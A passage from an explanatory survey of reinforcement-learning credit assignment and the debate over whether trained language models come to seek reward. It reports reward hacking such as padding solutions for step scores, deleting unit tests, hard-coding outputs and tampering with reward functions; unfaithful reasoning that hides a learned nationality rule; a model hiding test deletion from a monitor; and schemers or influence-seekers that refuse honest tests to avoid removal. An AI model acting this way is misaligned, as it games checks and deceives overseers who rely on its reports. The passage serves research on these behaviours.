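Another option is to train a process reward model, which scores the steps. This avoids restarting during training, but the reward model needs labeled steps to learn from. Early versions used human labels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes Math-Shepherd, which instead labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer.

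A step's correctness doesn't determine whether it is useful. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that you can't judge whether a step is correct from either uniform credit or credit for causing success, and proposes learning the credit and the step scores together from final outcomes. For training, though, usefulness may matter more, because a model can score perfectly on correctness by filling its answer with true but irrelevant statements that bring it no closer to the solution.

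*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) measures a chain's progress by counting how many of a reference solution's main points the chain has reached, so a failed attempt can still earn credit for a good first half. A valid solution that takes a different route could earn less credit.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, ask a general-purpose model one yes-or-no question about each step and add its standardized answers to the advantage. The method needs neither step labels nor a reference, and it provides a signal even when every attempt in a group fails. Agents trained this way on household tasks and web shopping dropped idle actions and explored instead of looping.

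In *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a slowly updated copy of the model serves as its teacher. The copy receives the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Given that reasoning, the copy then predicts each next token of the original model's attempt, and training moves the original model's predictions towards the copy's. Every token therefore gets its own training signal. The table shows the best test accuracy of Qwen3-8B within one hour and ten hours of training.

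| Task | Uniform credit, 1 h | Self-teacher, 1 h | Uniform credit, 10 h | Self-teacher, 10 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 48.0% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 82.9% |
| Biology | 30.5% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Materials | 70.9% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Tool use | 60.9% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

The average gap shrinks from 12 points after one hour to 3 after ten, roughly as expected if uniform credit is noisy but right on average, so that finer credit mostly saves time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit, because the teacher also uses the correct answer to find solutions that the model would not have sampled. And the teacher measures only whether a model with access to a solution would have written a token, not whether the token helped. If the teacher also tends to write "Let me see", training will not remove the habit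 from the model.

### How models game step rewards

Scoring steps is meant to stop flawed reasoning from earning credit when the answer happens to be right, but *G3PO* (2026) notes that later work found models exploiting the step scores too.

The simplest way for a model to exploit a reward summed over steps is to pad its solution. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one, and the model's reward is the sum. A correct three-step solution earns 2.7, and one with a wrong last step earns 1.9. If the model adds one true but pointless statement to the wrong solution, that solution earns 2.8, more than the correct one.

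According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a method called PURE prevents this by using the lowest future step score instead of the sum. The wrong solution then gets 0.1 however much the model pads it. But a solution that makes a mistake and corrects it also contains a step worth 0.1, so the minimum alone can't distinguish it from one that never corrects the mistake.

A model that scores its own steps may also systematically overrate them. Sullivan and Koller point out that few training runs use learned scorers because they are especially easy to game. Counting successful continuations is safer because the reward still comes from checking final answers, though a model can exploit a faulty checker under any of these methods.

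### Reasoning that does no work

Without discounting, a remark that neither helps nor hurts has an exact advantage of zero, so training does nothing on average to remove it. In the 2025 essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph compares such remarks to vestigial organs and argues that training reinforces patterns because they accompanied reward, whether or not they caused it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut a chain off after each token, made the model answer at once, and measured the difference between the answer's probability at that point and its probability after the full chain. The average difference is the chain's causal importance, which is zero if the reasoning never changes the answer's probability. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on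 40 puzzle tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18.

Reasoning can be useful and still get a low score, because a model might find the answer early and spend the rest of the chain checking it. So Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to recover the answer from it, these models did about 5 percentage points better on average than models that reasoned. On the other tasks, they did about 18 points worse.

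Better reasoning could still have helped on some of the tasks where the chain had little effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues had the model imitate expert reasoning on eight of these tasks before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples per task, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without any, and accuracy was clearly higher. This suggests that the model rarely sampled useful reasoning on these tasks, so there was little for reinforcement learning to reward. Adding a reward for causal importance also made the chains affect the answers more, but it didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

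Other studies disagree about how much of a typical chain is useful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 words such as "wait" and "but" per response and found that models often reason more efficiently without them. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models more of a reasoning trace raised their accuracy, mainly because of its content rather than its length or style. Both findings can be true if a chain contains essential steps and a lot of filler.

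### A reason that never appears in the text

In *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model had to assess loan applications, explain its reasoning and recommend a decision. The reward favored approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but the model was not told this. It learned the rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It described a $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for a Canadian applicant and as a sign of financial strain for an otherwise identical American.

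For Biddulph's essay, Arditi forced the trained model to give its recommendation without reasoning first. The model still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning, compared with about 50% for guessing. Biddulph concludes that the written reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format.

Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the reasoning does affect the recommendation. They took 1,200 chains that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and kept the original reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the decision mostly followed the original reasoning. It seems that nationality influences how the model describes the applicant, and the description then determines the recommendation. The reasoning is misleading about the cause, but the model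 still uses it when it's present, even though it can often do without it.

The experiment also shows how correlations present before training affect what a model learns to write. Arditi and colleagues tried several rules and checked, before training, whether the model was more often right when it cited the relevant attribute. If it was, training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often. If it wasn't, the model tended to cite it less. Suppose the rule is to approve applicants who spend more than they earn. A model that mentions income will usually reach the opposite decision and lose reward, so training discourages mentioning income even though the right answer depends on it. The changes were modest, and Arditi and colleagues call the results preliminary because it was hard to judge when a chain relied on an attribute.

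A penalty for length would give idle text a negative advantage. One commenter on Biddulph's essay expects that combining strong pressure towards short chains with a pure outcome reward would remove most vestigial reasoning on familiar inputs. Biddulph agrees that it probably would, but worries that the model might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

### Reading a chain of thought

Biddulph suggests asking why chains like the one being studied accompanied high reward during training, instead of how the chain helps the model reach its answer. A phrase may be common because it helped, because it appeared alongside something else that helped, or because the base model already used it and training didn't remove it. You can rule out some of these explanations by checking how often the base model writes the phrase and whether deleting it changes the answer.

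A missing reason is harder to interpret. The loan model's written reasons omitted the rule it had learned from reward, and larger models also leave out things that influenced their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one.

Even a long and apparently sincere attempt at a problem may be left over from earlier training. Biddulph discusses an OpenAI model that could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests, but lost reward if it openly planned to do so. It learned to write a lengthy attempt at a real solution and then delete the tests anyway. Biddulph first thought the attempt was meant to deceive the monitor, but later thought it more likely that the model had needed such attempts earlier in training, had sometimes given up at the end of one and deleted the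 tests, and had kept writing them because training never discouraged them. Chains saved at intervals during training could show which explanation is right.

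## The argument over whether reward-seeking thoughts can get started

A model can learn to delete its tests because deleting them worked before, without thinking about reward. It is less clear whether training could produce an agent that acts for the sake of reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it probably won't. Turner writes that prominent researchers in 2022 expected trained agents to maximize reward and seemed to think this followed from the definition of reinforcement learning.

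### The steps of the argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward explicitly.

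The argument has roughly four premises:

1. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the thinking that led to it.
2. Early in training, the agent thinks about the task and not about reward.
3. Training therefore builds motives about the task first.
4. Once the agent understands reward, it will see that pursuing reward would replace those motives, and it will avoid doing so.

Turner concludes that reward probably won't become the agent's main goal, although a weaker interest in reward may develop later.

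The main example is a robot that puts trash in a can while a person rewards it by pressing a button. The robot's network responds to the trash in front of it, so reward strengthens rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the robot discovers what the button does. Pressing the button itself would make it more likely to do so again, but a robot that cares about trash has no reason to want that and has a reason to avoid it, since a robot devoted to the button would leave the trash where it is.

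The argument depends on what the agent is thinking. Turner describes someone who goes out for pizza while thinking things like "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the shop is nearby". The taste of the pizza is rewarding, which makes those thoughts more likely. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have become more likely too. Turner accepts that this is a path to becoming a reward optimizer.

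Turner sees no reason for the robot to start out with the thought "if putting trash away leads to reward, pick it up" or, if it trains in a blue room, "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, pick it up". Both thoughts would precede the same successful action and receive the same credit.

The comparison works for one room and one task, but it is weaker for an agent with varied training. The blue wall disappears when the robot moves to another room, whereas reward follows success everywhere. Turner acknowledges that training on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could strengthen thinking about reward across all of them. If a model trains equally on fifty tasks, a motive specific to mazes can get credit in only 2% of its training, while a thought about reward could get credit in all of it. But a motive such as "do what the user asked" could also get credit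 in all of it, so varied training favors general motives rather than reward in particular.

The robot might also press the button by accident while exploring. Reward would then strengthen the button press, whatever the robot had been thinking. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. This is practical for a physical button but harder for a programming agent that must be able to edit the files containing the tests that score it.

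### What Turner withdrew

In the first version of the essay, Turner claimed that an agent could become a reward optimizer only if it was already thinking about reward when it first received some, since otherwise credit assignment would have no such thoughts to strengthen. Writing as TurnTrout (2022), Turner replaced this with a more cautious claim. An agent might predict that pizza will be rewarding and separately run the routine for eating it. Credit assignment could connect the two into a new motive, even if the prediction had played no part in the decision. Turner now says only that this is one of several directions in which motives could develop, and that the most direct route to a reward optimizer seems to start from decisions already motivated by reward.

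In November 2022 Turner also withdrew the general claim that policy gradients reinforce antecedent computations, meaning whatever the network was computing before the reward arrived. The essay now says that reward shapes the agent's thinking by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

A small change to the earlier carrying unit shows why the general claim is false. The unit still receives $x=3$, with $w=0.5$ and $b=-1$, so its output is 0.5, but $v$ is now −2, so the unit makes the sampled word less likely. The word has a probability of 0.4 and an advantage of +1. With a step size of 0.01, $w$ falls by 0.036 and $b$ by 0.012, and the unit's output drops from 0.5 to 0.38. The unit was active just before the reward, but the reward weakened it because its activity had made the rewarded word less likely.

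The withdrawn claim is still a fair approximation for thoughts that a model writes out, because the update has terms only for text the model sampled. It is a poor approximation for computed steps. Reward can weaken a computation that was running, as it does here, and it can also build a new one, as it did in the Sokoban agents that learned to plan.

In a footnote, Turner keeps a weaker version of the idea, that an agent learns more easily when it can build on concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves can learn to run from large furry animals in general after one frightening encounter with a bear. Early motives are therefore likely to shape later ones, but they don't prevent new ones from forming.

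Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thought the informal argument would rule out too much. If GPT-3 began with statistical associations between words, one could also ask how gradient descent ever found the behavior of thinking about what the words mean. This is a good objection to the idea that a computation must exist before training can produce it. But GPT-3 learned by predicting text, so it was given the right answer for every word and had nothing to explore, while an agent that learns from reward gets feedback only on what it tries. Christiano anticipated this reply and did not think that difficulty with exploration would make the argument work.

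### When reward and the task come apart

The trash robot never has to try the button, so its exploration is incomplete. Christiano doubts that incomplete exploration is enough to make an agent care about the task instead of reward, unless the reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Christiano calls this an extremely strong condition. It might hold if the reward were accurate in every ordinary situation and went wrong only if the agent seized control of it. But in training on human feedback, the agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating.

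Suppose raters approve 80% of a model's answers when it simply tries to help and 82% when it first considers what the rater wants to hear. The thought about the rater therefore has an advantage of about 0.02. If it occurs in one answer out of a thousand, the exact gradient on its logit is 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. This is tiny, but it has the same sign at every update and grows as the thought becomes more common.

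The model could also gain those two percentage points without thinking about the rater. If raters like compliments, reward will strengthen compliments directly. A model with enough such habits may earn nearly as much reward as one that reasons about its ratings, in which case the reasoning would add little. So Christiano's objection is strong evidence that a pure task motive won't last under imperfect rewards, but weaker evidence about what replaces it.

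Steven Byrnes answered Christiano by looking at the order of events. In the first few examples an agent meets, reward may closely follow completion of the task. The agent might come to want the task done, the reward, or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the task done and is by then fairly smart and aware of its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where reward and task completion don't go together, because experiencing them would change what it wants.

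People who have never taken cocaine can predict that taking it often would change their priorities, and can decide not to start. Byrnes points out that an agent has to explore selectively anyway, since one that tried everything would eventually drop an anvil on its own head. The same foresight could also keep it from trying experiences that would alter its motives.

Christiano and Byrnes partly agree. Byrnes would have weakened the essay's claim to say only that an agent trained on reward need not end up pursuing it. Byrnes also grants that training favors a policy with slightly higher reward if other things are equal, but adds that they may not be. Regularization, for example, penalizes some policies more than others and could outweigh a small difference in reward.

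Foresight can also lead an agent towards reward. Another commenter imagined an agent that likes raspberries but knows that collecting blueberries would earn it more reward. By Byrnes's reasoning, it should avoid blueberries so that it doesn't come to like them. But according to a well-known argument about learned goals, it will collect blueberries so that training doesn't change its liking for raspberries. Byrnes suggested that the predictions differ because they assume different kinds of learning. An agent that learns continually from each experience has reason to avoid blueberries, but one whose whole policy is updated at the end of an episode, according to how much reward it earned, has reason to earn as much as possible in order to keep its other goals.

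Byrnes's defense works only if the agent can choose its experiences. The robot can walk away from the button, but a language model in training can't decline the questions engineers choose for it. It can only influence which answers it samples. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their own exploration when they have enough information about their training.

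The defense also requires the agent to acquire a task motive, and enough understanding to protect it, before imperfect rewards change that motive. If the two percentage points in the rating example are present from the first update, the motive the agent later protects may already include a desire for approval.

### The evolution analogy

Training favors agents that earn a lot of reward, which is one reason to expect it to produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that aims at it. Turner's example is evolution, which favored animals that passed on their genes but did not produce people who try to maximize their genetic fitness.

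Part of the reason is that selection can't separate a property from whatever always accompanies it. Suppose an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. If the reward is imperfect, however, earning reward and doing the task don't always coincide, so selection can begin to separate them, and Christiano's objection applies again.

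Turner uses the analogy mainly to refute the claim that selection for reward must produce a reward optimizer. It is enough for that, but it gives little idea of how likely a reward optimizer is.

Human motives are also hard to use as evidence. Christiano thinks we learn little from people's failure to pursue reward, because so much goes on in a brain besides reinforcement learning. To Christiano, people's wishes for their children and their fear of death don't look like products of an internal reward signal. Byrnes answers that any agent that learns from reward and models the world has code for many other things, and we would still call it a reinforcement learning agent. Byrnes also distinguishes evolution from learning within a lifetime, in which reward depends on things such as hunger, sex and friendship.

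Turner admits that the argument doesn't fit people perfectly. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people who had to choose between pizza without pleasure and pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Turner says in the same essay that the best remaining evidence for reward optimizers is that some people strongly value reward. Turner doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same, so the pizza choice may be an imperfect test of whether people value reward.

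Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, expects reward to be hard to learn as a goal because an agent usually doesn't observe it during an episode. The agent sees text or video, and the training procedure applies the reward afterwards. Ngo compares this to people, who care about their children more readily than about their genes. One respondent argued that people knew nothing about genes while they were evolving, but an AI system may understand reward while it is being trained. The respondent suggested comparing the wish for children with the wish to leave a legacy, which people also have even though nobody observes their own legacy.

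Ngo also asked what reward could mean to an agent outside training. An agent that cared about reward might try to get its current episode into the training data. The reply was that training would discourage this. If an agent misbehaves to make engineers train on the episode, and they do, the misbehavior earns a low reward and the update makes it less likely. Updates only use episodes that enter training, so they favor doing well in those episodes and give no credit for getting into them.

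### Which algorithms the argument covers

Some algorithms, such as value iteration, are guaranteed to find whatever earns the most reward. Value iteration keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Its value spreads backward round by round until it reaches the agent's current state, and the agent travels to get it, as one reader remarked some people do. The agent can learn this without having tried the drug, as in Hanna and Corrado's corridor. The guarantee holds because the algorithm considers every state and action, which a real agent in a large world can't do.

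Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a broad range of algorithms optimize reward. AlphaZero, for instance, chooses moves by searching for those that lead to a win. Turner agreed that such algorithms optimize reward, and in September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients such as PPO and REINFORCE. Most of the language-model experiments described so far use these methods, so the restricted claim still covers much of current training.

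Gwern then objected that the restriction doesn't work either, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that internally runs a different algorithm. The example is a choice between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the rewards are then swapped, it keeps pulling the left lever until it has had a lot more training. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and trains on levers whose rewards sometimes swap, can learn to switch levers after perhaps five failures in a row, even once its weights are fixed. If the input also showed which lever currently gave the reward, the network could learn to switch without failing first.

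Wang (2018) demonstrates this kind of learning in an experiment. A model-free algorithm trained a recurrent network on pairs of options whose reward probabilities changed every episode. The trained network ran its own reinforcement learning procedure. It kept an estimate of value, balanced trying new options against using the best one so far, and adjusted its choices as it went.

This is a clear counterexample to the sentence that Turner withdrew. The network starts without a computation that uses reward, and ordinary policy gradients build one because reward is part of the input and using it leads to better choices. Gwern adds that the same training may not build one if the network is too small, has too little data or doesn't train for long enough.

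The network isn't necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, though. Pulling the rewarded lever is the entire task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. A better test would give the network a false record of past rewards. If it followed that record instead of pulling the lever that actually gives reward, it would be much closer to what Turner means.

Language models usually don't receive their reward as input while they write an answer, so they lack this direct way of learning to use it. They may still see test results from earlier attempts, or instructions about grading, and either could give them something similar to learn from.

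Each side thinks the other has described a narrow special case. One commenter wrote that anyone who reads the standard textbook will see how rarely Turner's thesis applies to current AI. Another answered that the textbook's guarantees assume an agent will try everything, which real agents don't. Both can be right, because training without full exploration may produce an agent that optimizes reward but isn't guaranteed to.

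### What people mean by reward hacking

By 2025, language models often passed programming tests by writing the expected outputs into their code instead of solving the problem. People asked Turner whether this showed that reward was the optimization target after all. In a second essay, published that December, Turner answers that it doesn't, because the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behavior. One is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the highest number. The other is specification gaming, or earning reward through a solution the designers did not intend. Turner considers nearly all the reward hacking observed by then to be specification gaming.

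Reward-seeking is also a distinct concept. It means choosing actions according to what one believes will be rewarded, whether reward is the end or a means to something else. An agent can do this while completing the task exactly as intended.

| What the agent does | Specification gaming? | Reward-seeking? | Reward optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes test outputs because similar shortcuts worked before | Yes | No | Can't tell |
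| Writes correct code because it expects the grader to reward it | No | Yes | Can't tell |
| Hard-codes test outputs because it expects the grader to accept them | Yes | Yes | Can't tell |
| Reliably takes reward over a finished task when it can't have both | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The first three rows end in "can't tell" because the agent never has to choose between the task and the reward in those cases. The agent in the last row isn't necessarily reward-seeking, because Turner's definition would also include an agent that pressed a reward button purely out of habit.

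Separating these terms resolves several disagreements. Frequent test-hacking is compatible with Turner's argument, because a model can learn the shortcut as a habit. Olli Järviniemi praised *Reward is not the optimization target* in a review but later clarified that reward-seeking behavior is compatible with the essay's main point and, in Järviniemi's view, very likely, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as an example. Turner would call this specification gaming, but neither thinks it establishes what the model's ultimate goal is.

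Another commenter insisted that reinforcement learning agents optimize reward by definition, since engineers program them to change their behavior until they earn more of it. This is true of the training procedure, but Turner's claim is about the motives of the agent it produces. A procedure that selects for high reward can produce an agent that cares only about trash.

The reply to Ngo makes a similar point for the opposing side, predicting that a system selected for earning reward across a wide range of tasks will keep finding ways to earn it in new situations, whether or not it thinks about reward. Turner could accept this for situations like those in training. The two sides disagree about what such a system would do when it can get the reward without doing the task, and whether small, persistent errors in the reward will have taught it to prefer doing so.

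### What Turner still predicts

Turner has given up one of the original arguments, which held that reward could become an agent's primary goal only if the agent started seeking it early in training, before it had learned what reward was. That seemed reasonable for a robot that learns everything from scratch, and it seems to describe people too, who care about their friends long before they learn that brains have reward systems. But a language model is pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so it can have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen them. Turner had noted in the 2022 essay that pretraining would change the starting point, but had not yet analysed how.

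Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Pretrained models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act on it if they classify themselves as smart AIs. It also seems easy to produce a reward optimizer on purpose, perhaps just by telling a language model to maximize its reward.

The rest of the argument is somewhat weaker without the claim that task motives come first. A model that already knows about reward may have no established task motive to protect against it. But it also starts with many other ideas about why one might do a task, such as being helpful, being curious or following instructions. Reward then strengthens whichever of these ideas lead to rewarded answers. The outcome depends on how common each motive is at the start and how much reward it leads to. The behavioral selection model uses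 the same two quantities to predict an AI system's motives.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and cites a 2024 experiment as evidence. In it, Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was obviously broken.

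That is about one trial in 4,100, which is far from a reliable preference for reward. But in a training run with 5.3 million answers, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, behavior this frequent would occur about 1,300 times even if reward never made it more common. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this version of Claude was not a reward optimizer, but it does little to show that such behavior is too rare to occur in training and be reinforced.

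It also tested only tampering. An agent could value reward above everything else and still earn it legitimately, perhaps because tampering is difficult or risky. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably for this, because different motives can lead to identical behavior. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copying how AIs talk in its training data. It might also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Later studies of production models count such sentences, which can show how often reward comes up but not which of these explanations is right.

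Turner turned the prediction into two questions with explicit criteria. The first resolves "yes" if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication describes a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
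- It learned this from standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward and no fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

The last condition makes the question narrower than the 2022 definition, which depends only on what the agent prefers. The condition may also be hard to apply. Hard-coding a program's outputs is an unintended way to pass a test, but it is arguably also deceptive about whether the program works. And the answer would still be "no" if a model tampered 40% of the time, although most people would find that alarming.

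The second question asks whether reward optimization can arise without help from what models have read about AI. It resolves "yes" if the first question does and researchers also meet at least one of these conditions:

- They replicate the result in a model whose training data contained no text about AI.
- They remove the model's stereotypes about badly behaved AI, using a method that earlier work has shown to be reliable, and the behavior persists.
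- They provide a credible analysis showing that the behavior came from reinforcement learning alone.

A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second would fit Turner's current view that reward optimization might arise in language models when pretraining supplies the thought of seeking reward and reward then strengthens it. Two "yes" answers would be more surprising, because they would suggest that an agent can learn to pursue reward without first reading about the idea, just as the recurrent network learned to use its record of past rewards.

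## Mathematical models of how rare reward-seeking reasoning spreads

Suppose that in one of every hundred attempts, a language model considers how its answer will be graded, perhaps because its training data describes AIs that do. Reinforcement learning might make this thought common or leave it rare. In the softmax calculation, how fast the thought's probability grows depends on its current probability and on how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Researchers have built several mathematical models to estimate how these two quantities change over a full training run.

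### Selection by behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, predicts that a pattern of thought gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces causes training to select it, weighted by how likely the pattern was to begin with. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions would change without it. A motive, in this model, is a tendency to choose actions that the AI believes will lead to a certain result, and it need not correspond to a separate part of the network.

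To find out how strongly training selects a motive, you trace the consequences of pursuing it. The essay's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the reward log. If it edits the log without changing the reward used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't edit the log, it has to pass the tests to get a high number, so training strengthens the motive.

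Very different motives can earn the maximum reward. A reward-seeker tries to get reward directly. A schemer wants something it can obtain only after training, such as long-term power, and earns reward to survive training. A mixture of narrow motives, such as passing the visible tests and pleasing the reward model, can do equally well if it covers every training task. Capable agents of all three types would write much the same code in training, so training on reward can't favor one type over the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly concludes that if reward-seekers and models that do what their developers intend score equally well, adding more training tasks isn't enough to separate them.

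Agents with the intended motives earn slightly less reward when the reward has errors. For example, an agent that wants correct code will fail a faulty test that accepts only a wrong output. But training rarely continues until only the best-scoring motives remain, so an intended motive may persist despite a small disadvantage.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes reward-seekers as one kind of fitness-seeker, a wider family of AIs that pursue selection itself or something that closely leads to it. One type cares about reward for the whole attempt, and another cares only about the return that follows its current action. These two quantities are equal when there is a single undiscounted reward at the end. An influence-seeker wants to keep its influence over the AI's behavior and will give up reward to do so. Redwood's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes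 current models' misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to that of fitness-seekers.

The motives come apart in what Redwood calls an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the AI high reward for obvious misbehavior.

| Motive | Why it earns reward in training | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward is what it wants | Takes the reward |
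| Influence-seeker | Reward preserves its influence | Refuses, to avoid being removed |
| Schemer | Reward lets it pursue its goal later | Usually refuses, for the same reason |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Each motive suits some of the tasks | Depends on which motives the test triggers |

The test works only if the AI believes the offer. Training against the test's results could also teach a reward-seeker to distrust such offers, or replace it with an influence-seeker that passes the test.

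When motives earn the same reward, the outcome depends on what the essays call implicit priors, which favor different motives. One general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers. But a schemer needs extra reasoning about when reward serves its goal, and Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning could atrophy if it never changes what the schemer does in training. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors matters.

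The model also omits processes that may matter more than selection. When Oliver Habryka promoted the essay on the forum where it appeared, he noted that it doesn't cover reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. The essay also acknowledges that early accidents could dominate. If training penalizes a clumsy form of cheating a few times, the AI may never try a subtler form that would have earned reward.

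### Equal rewards and unequal starts

Geodesic models the problem of equal rewards as a small calculation with three hidden motives: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The ineffective motive usually fails the task. The other two usually succeed in training, but the misaligned motive usually fails in new situations. Training never includes those situations, so the aligned and misaligned motives always have the same advantage.

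A small initial lead for one motive can become a large one. Suppose attempts with either successful motive always receive a reward of 1, and those with the ineffective motive always receive 0. The model starts with 6% aligned, 4% misaligned and 90% ineffective attempts. Under exact softmax updates, by the time the model succeeds in 99% of attempts, about 91.5% of all attempts are aligned and 7.5% are misaligned. The ratio of aligned to misaligned attempts has grown from 1.5:1 to about 12:1. If the aligned and misaligned starting percentages are swapped, the misaligned motive dominates instead. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with different starting splits had indistinguishable learning curves on the training task, so a developer could not have told them apart from the success rate alone.

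A behavior that earns less reward can still spread faster at first if it starts out much more common. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks but can cheat on all of them, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If the model starts with 9% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 90% failures, the average reward is 0.082. The push toward each behavior is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which gives 0.09 × 0.718, or 0.065, for honesty and 0.01 × 0.918, or 0.009, for cheating. Honesty therefore grows faster at first. Once nearly all attempts are honest, cheating still has an advantage of about 0.2, and with enough further training cheating takes over. With small groups and large steps, some runs learned to cheat much earlier because they happened to sample cheating in the first few updates.

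In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied how training selects a policy in a language model. They taught Gemma 3 1B to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about half the time.

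They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model took on the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the underlying questions were the same. In a larger version with six labels, training on any three made the model refuse questions with the other three. So reward can select a whole policy, including behavior that was never tested during training. But Barzdukas and colleagues built the characters to be separate and easy to recognize, and motives in an ordinary model may be less distinct.

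### A thought with a temporary advantage

Early in training, a model that uses reward-seeking reasoning to work out what the grader rewards may do better than one that relies on poorly learned habits. *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, examines whether this advantage lasts long enough for the reasoning to spread. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, for whatever purpose, and then acts accordingly.

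The essay's toy model sorts every attempt into one of two classes. In a given environment, meaning one type of training task, the expected reward is

$$R=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the propensity, or the chance that the attempt contains reward-seeking reasoning. The reward-seeking skill $s_R$ is the average reward of attempts that contain it, and the local skill $s_L$ is the average reward of the others. Each of the three lies between 0 and 1 and is the sigmoid of an underlying number, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and likewise for $s_R$ with $x$ and $s_L$ with $y$. Following the gradient of $R$ gives

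$$\dot z=\alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s_R-s_L)$$

$$\dot x=\alpha_x\,p\,s_R(1-s_R),\qquad \dot y=\alpha_y\,(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The constants $\alpha$, called learnabilities, set how fast each quantity changes for a given gradient. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The propensity rises only while reward-seeking attempts receive more reward than other attempts.

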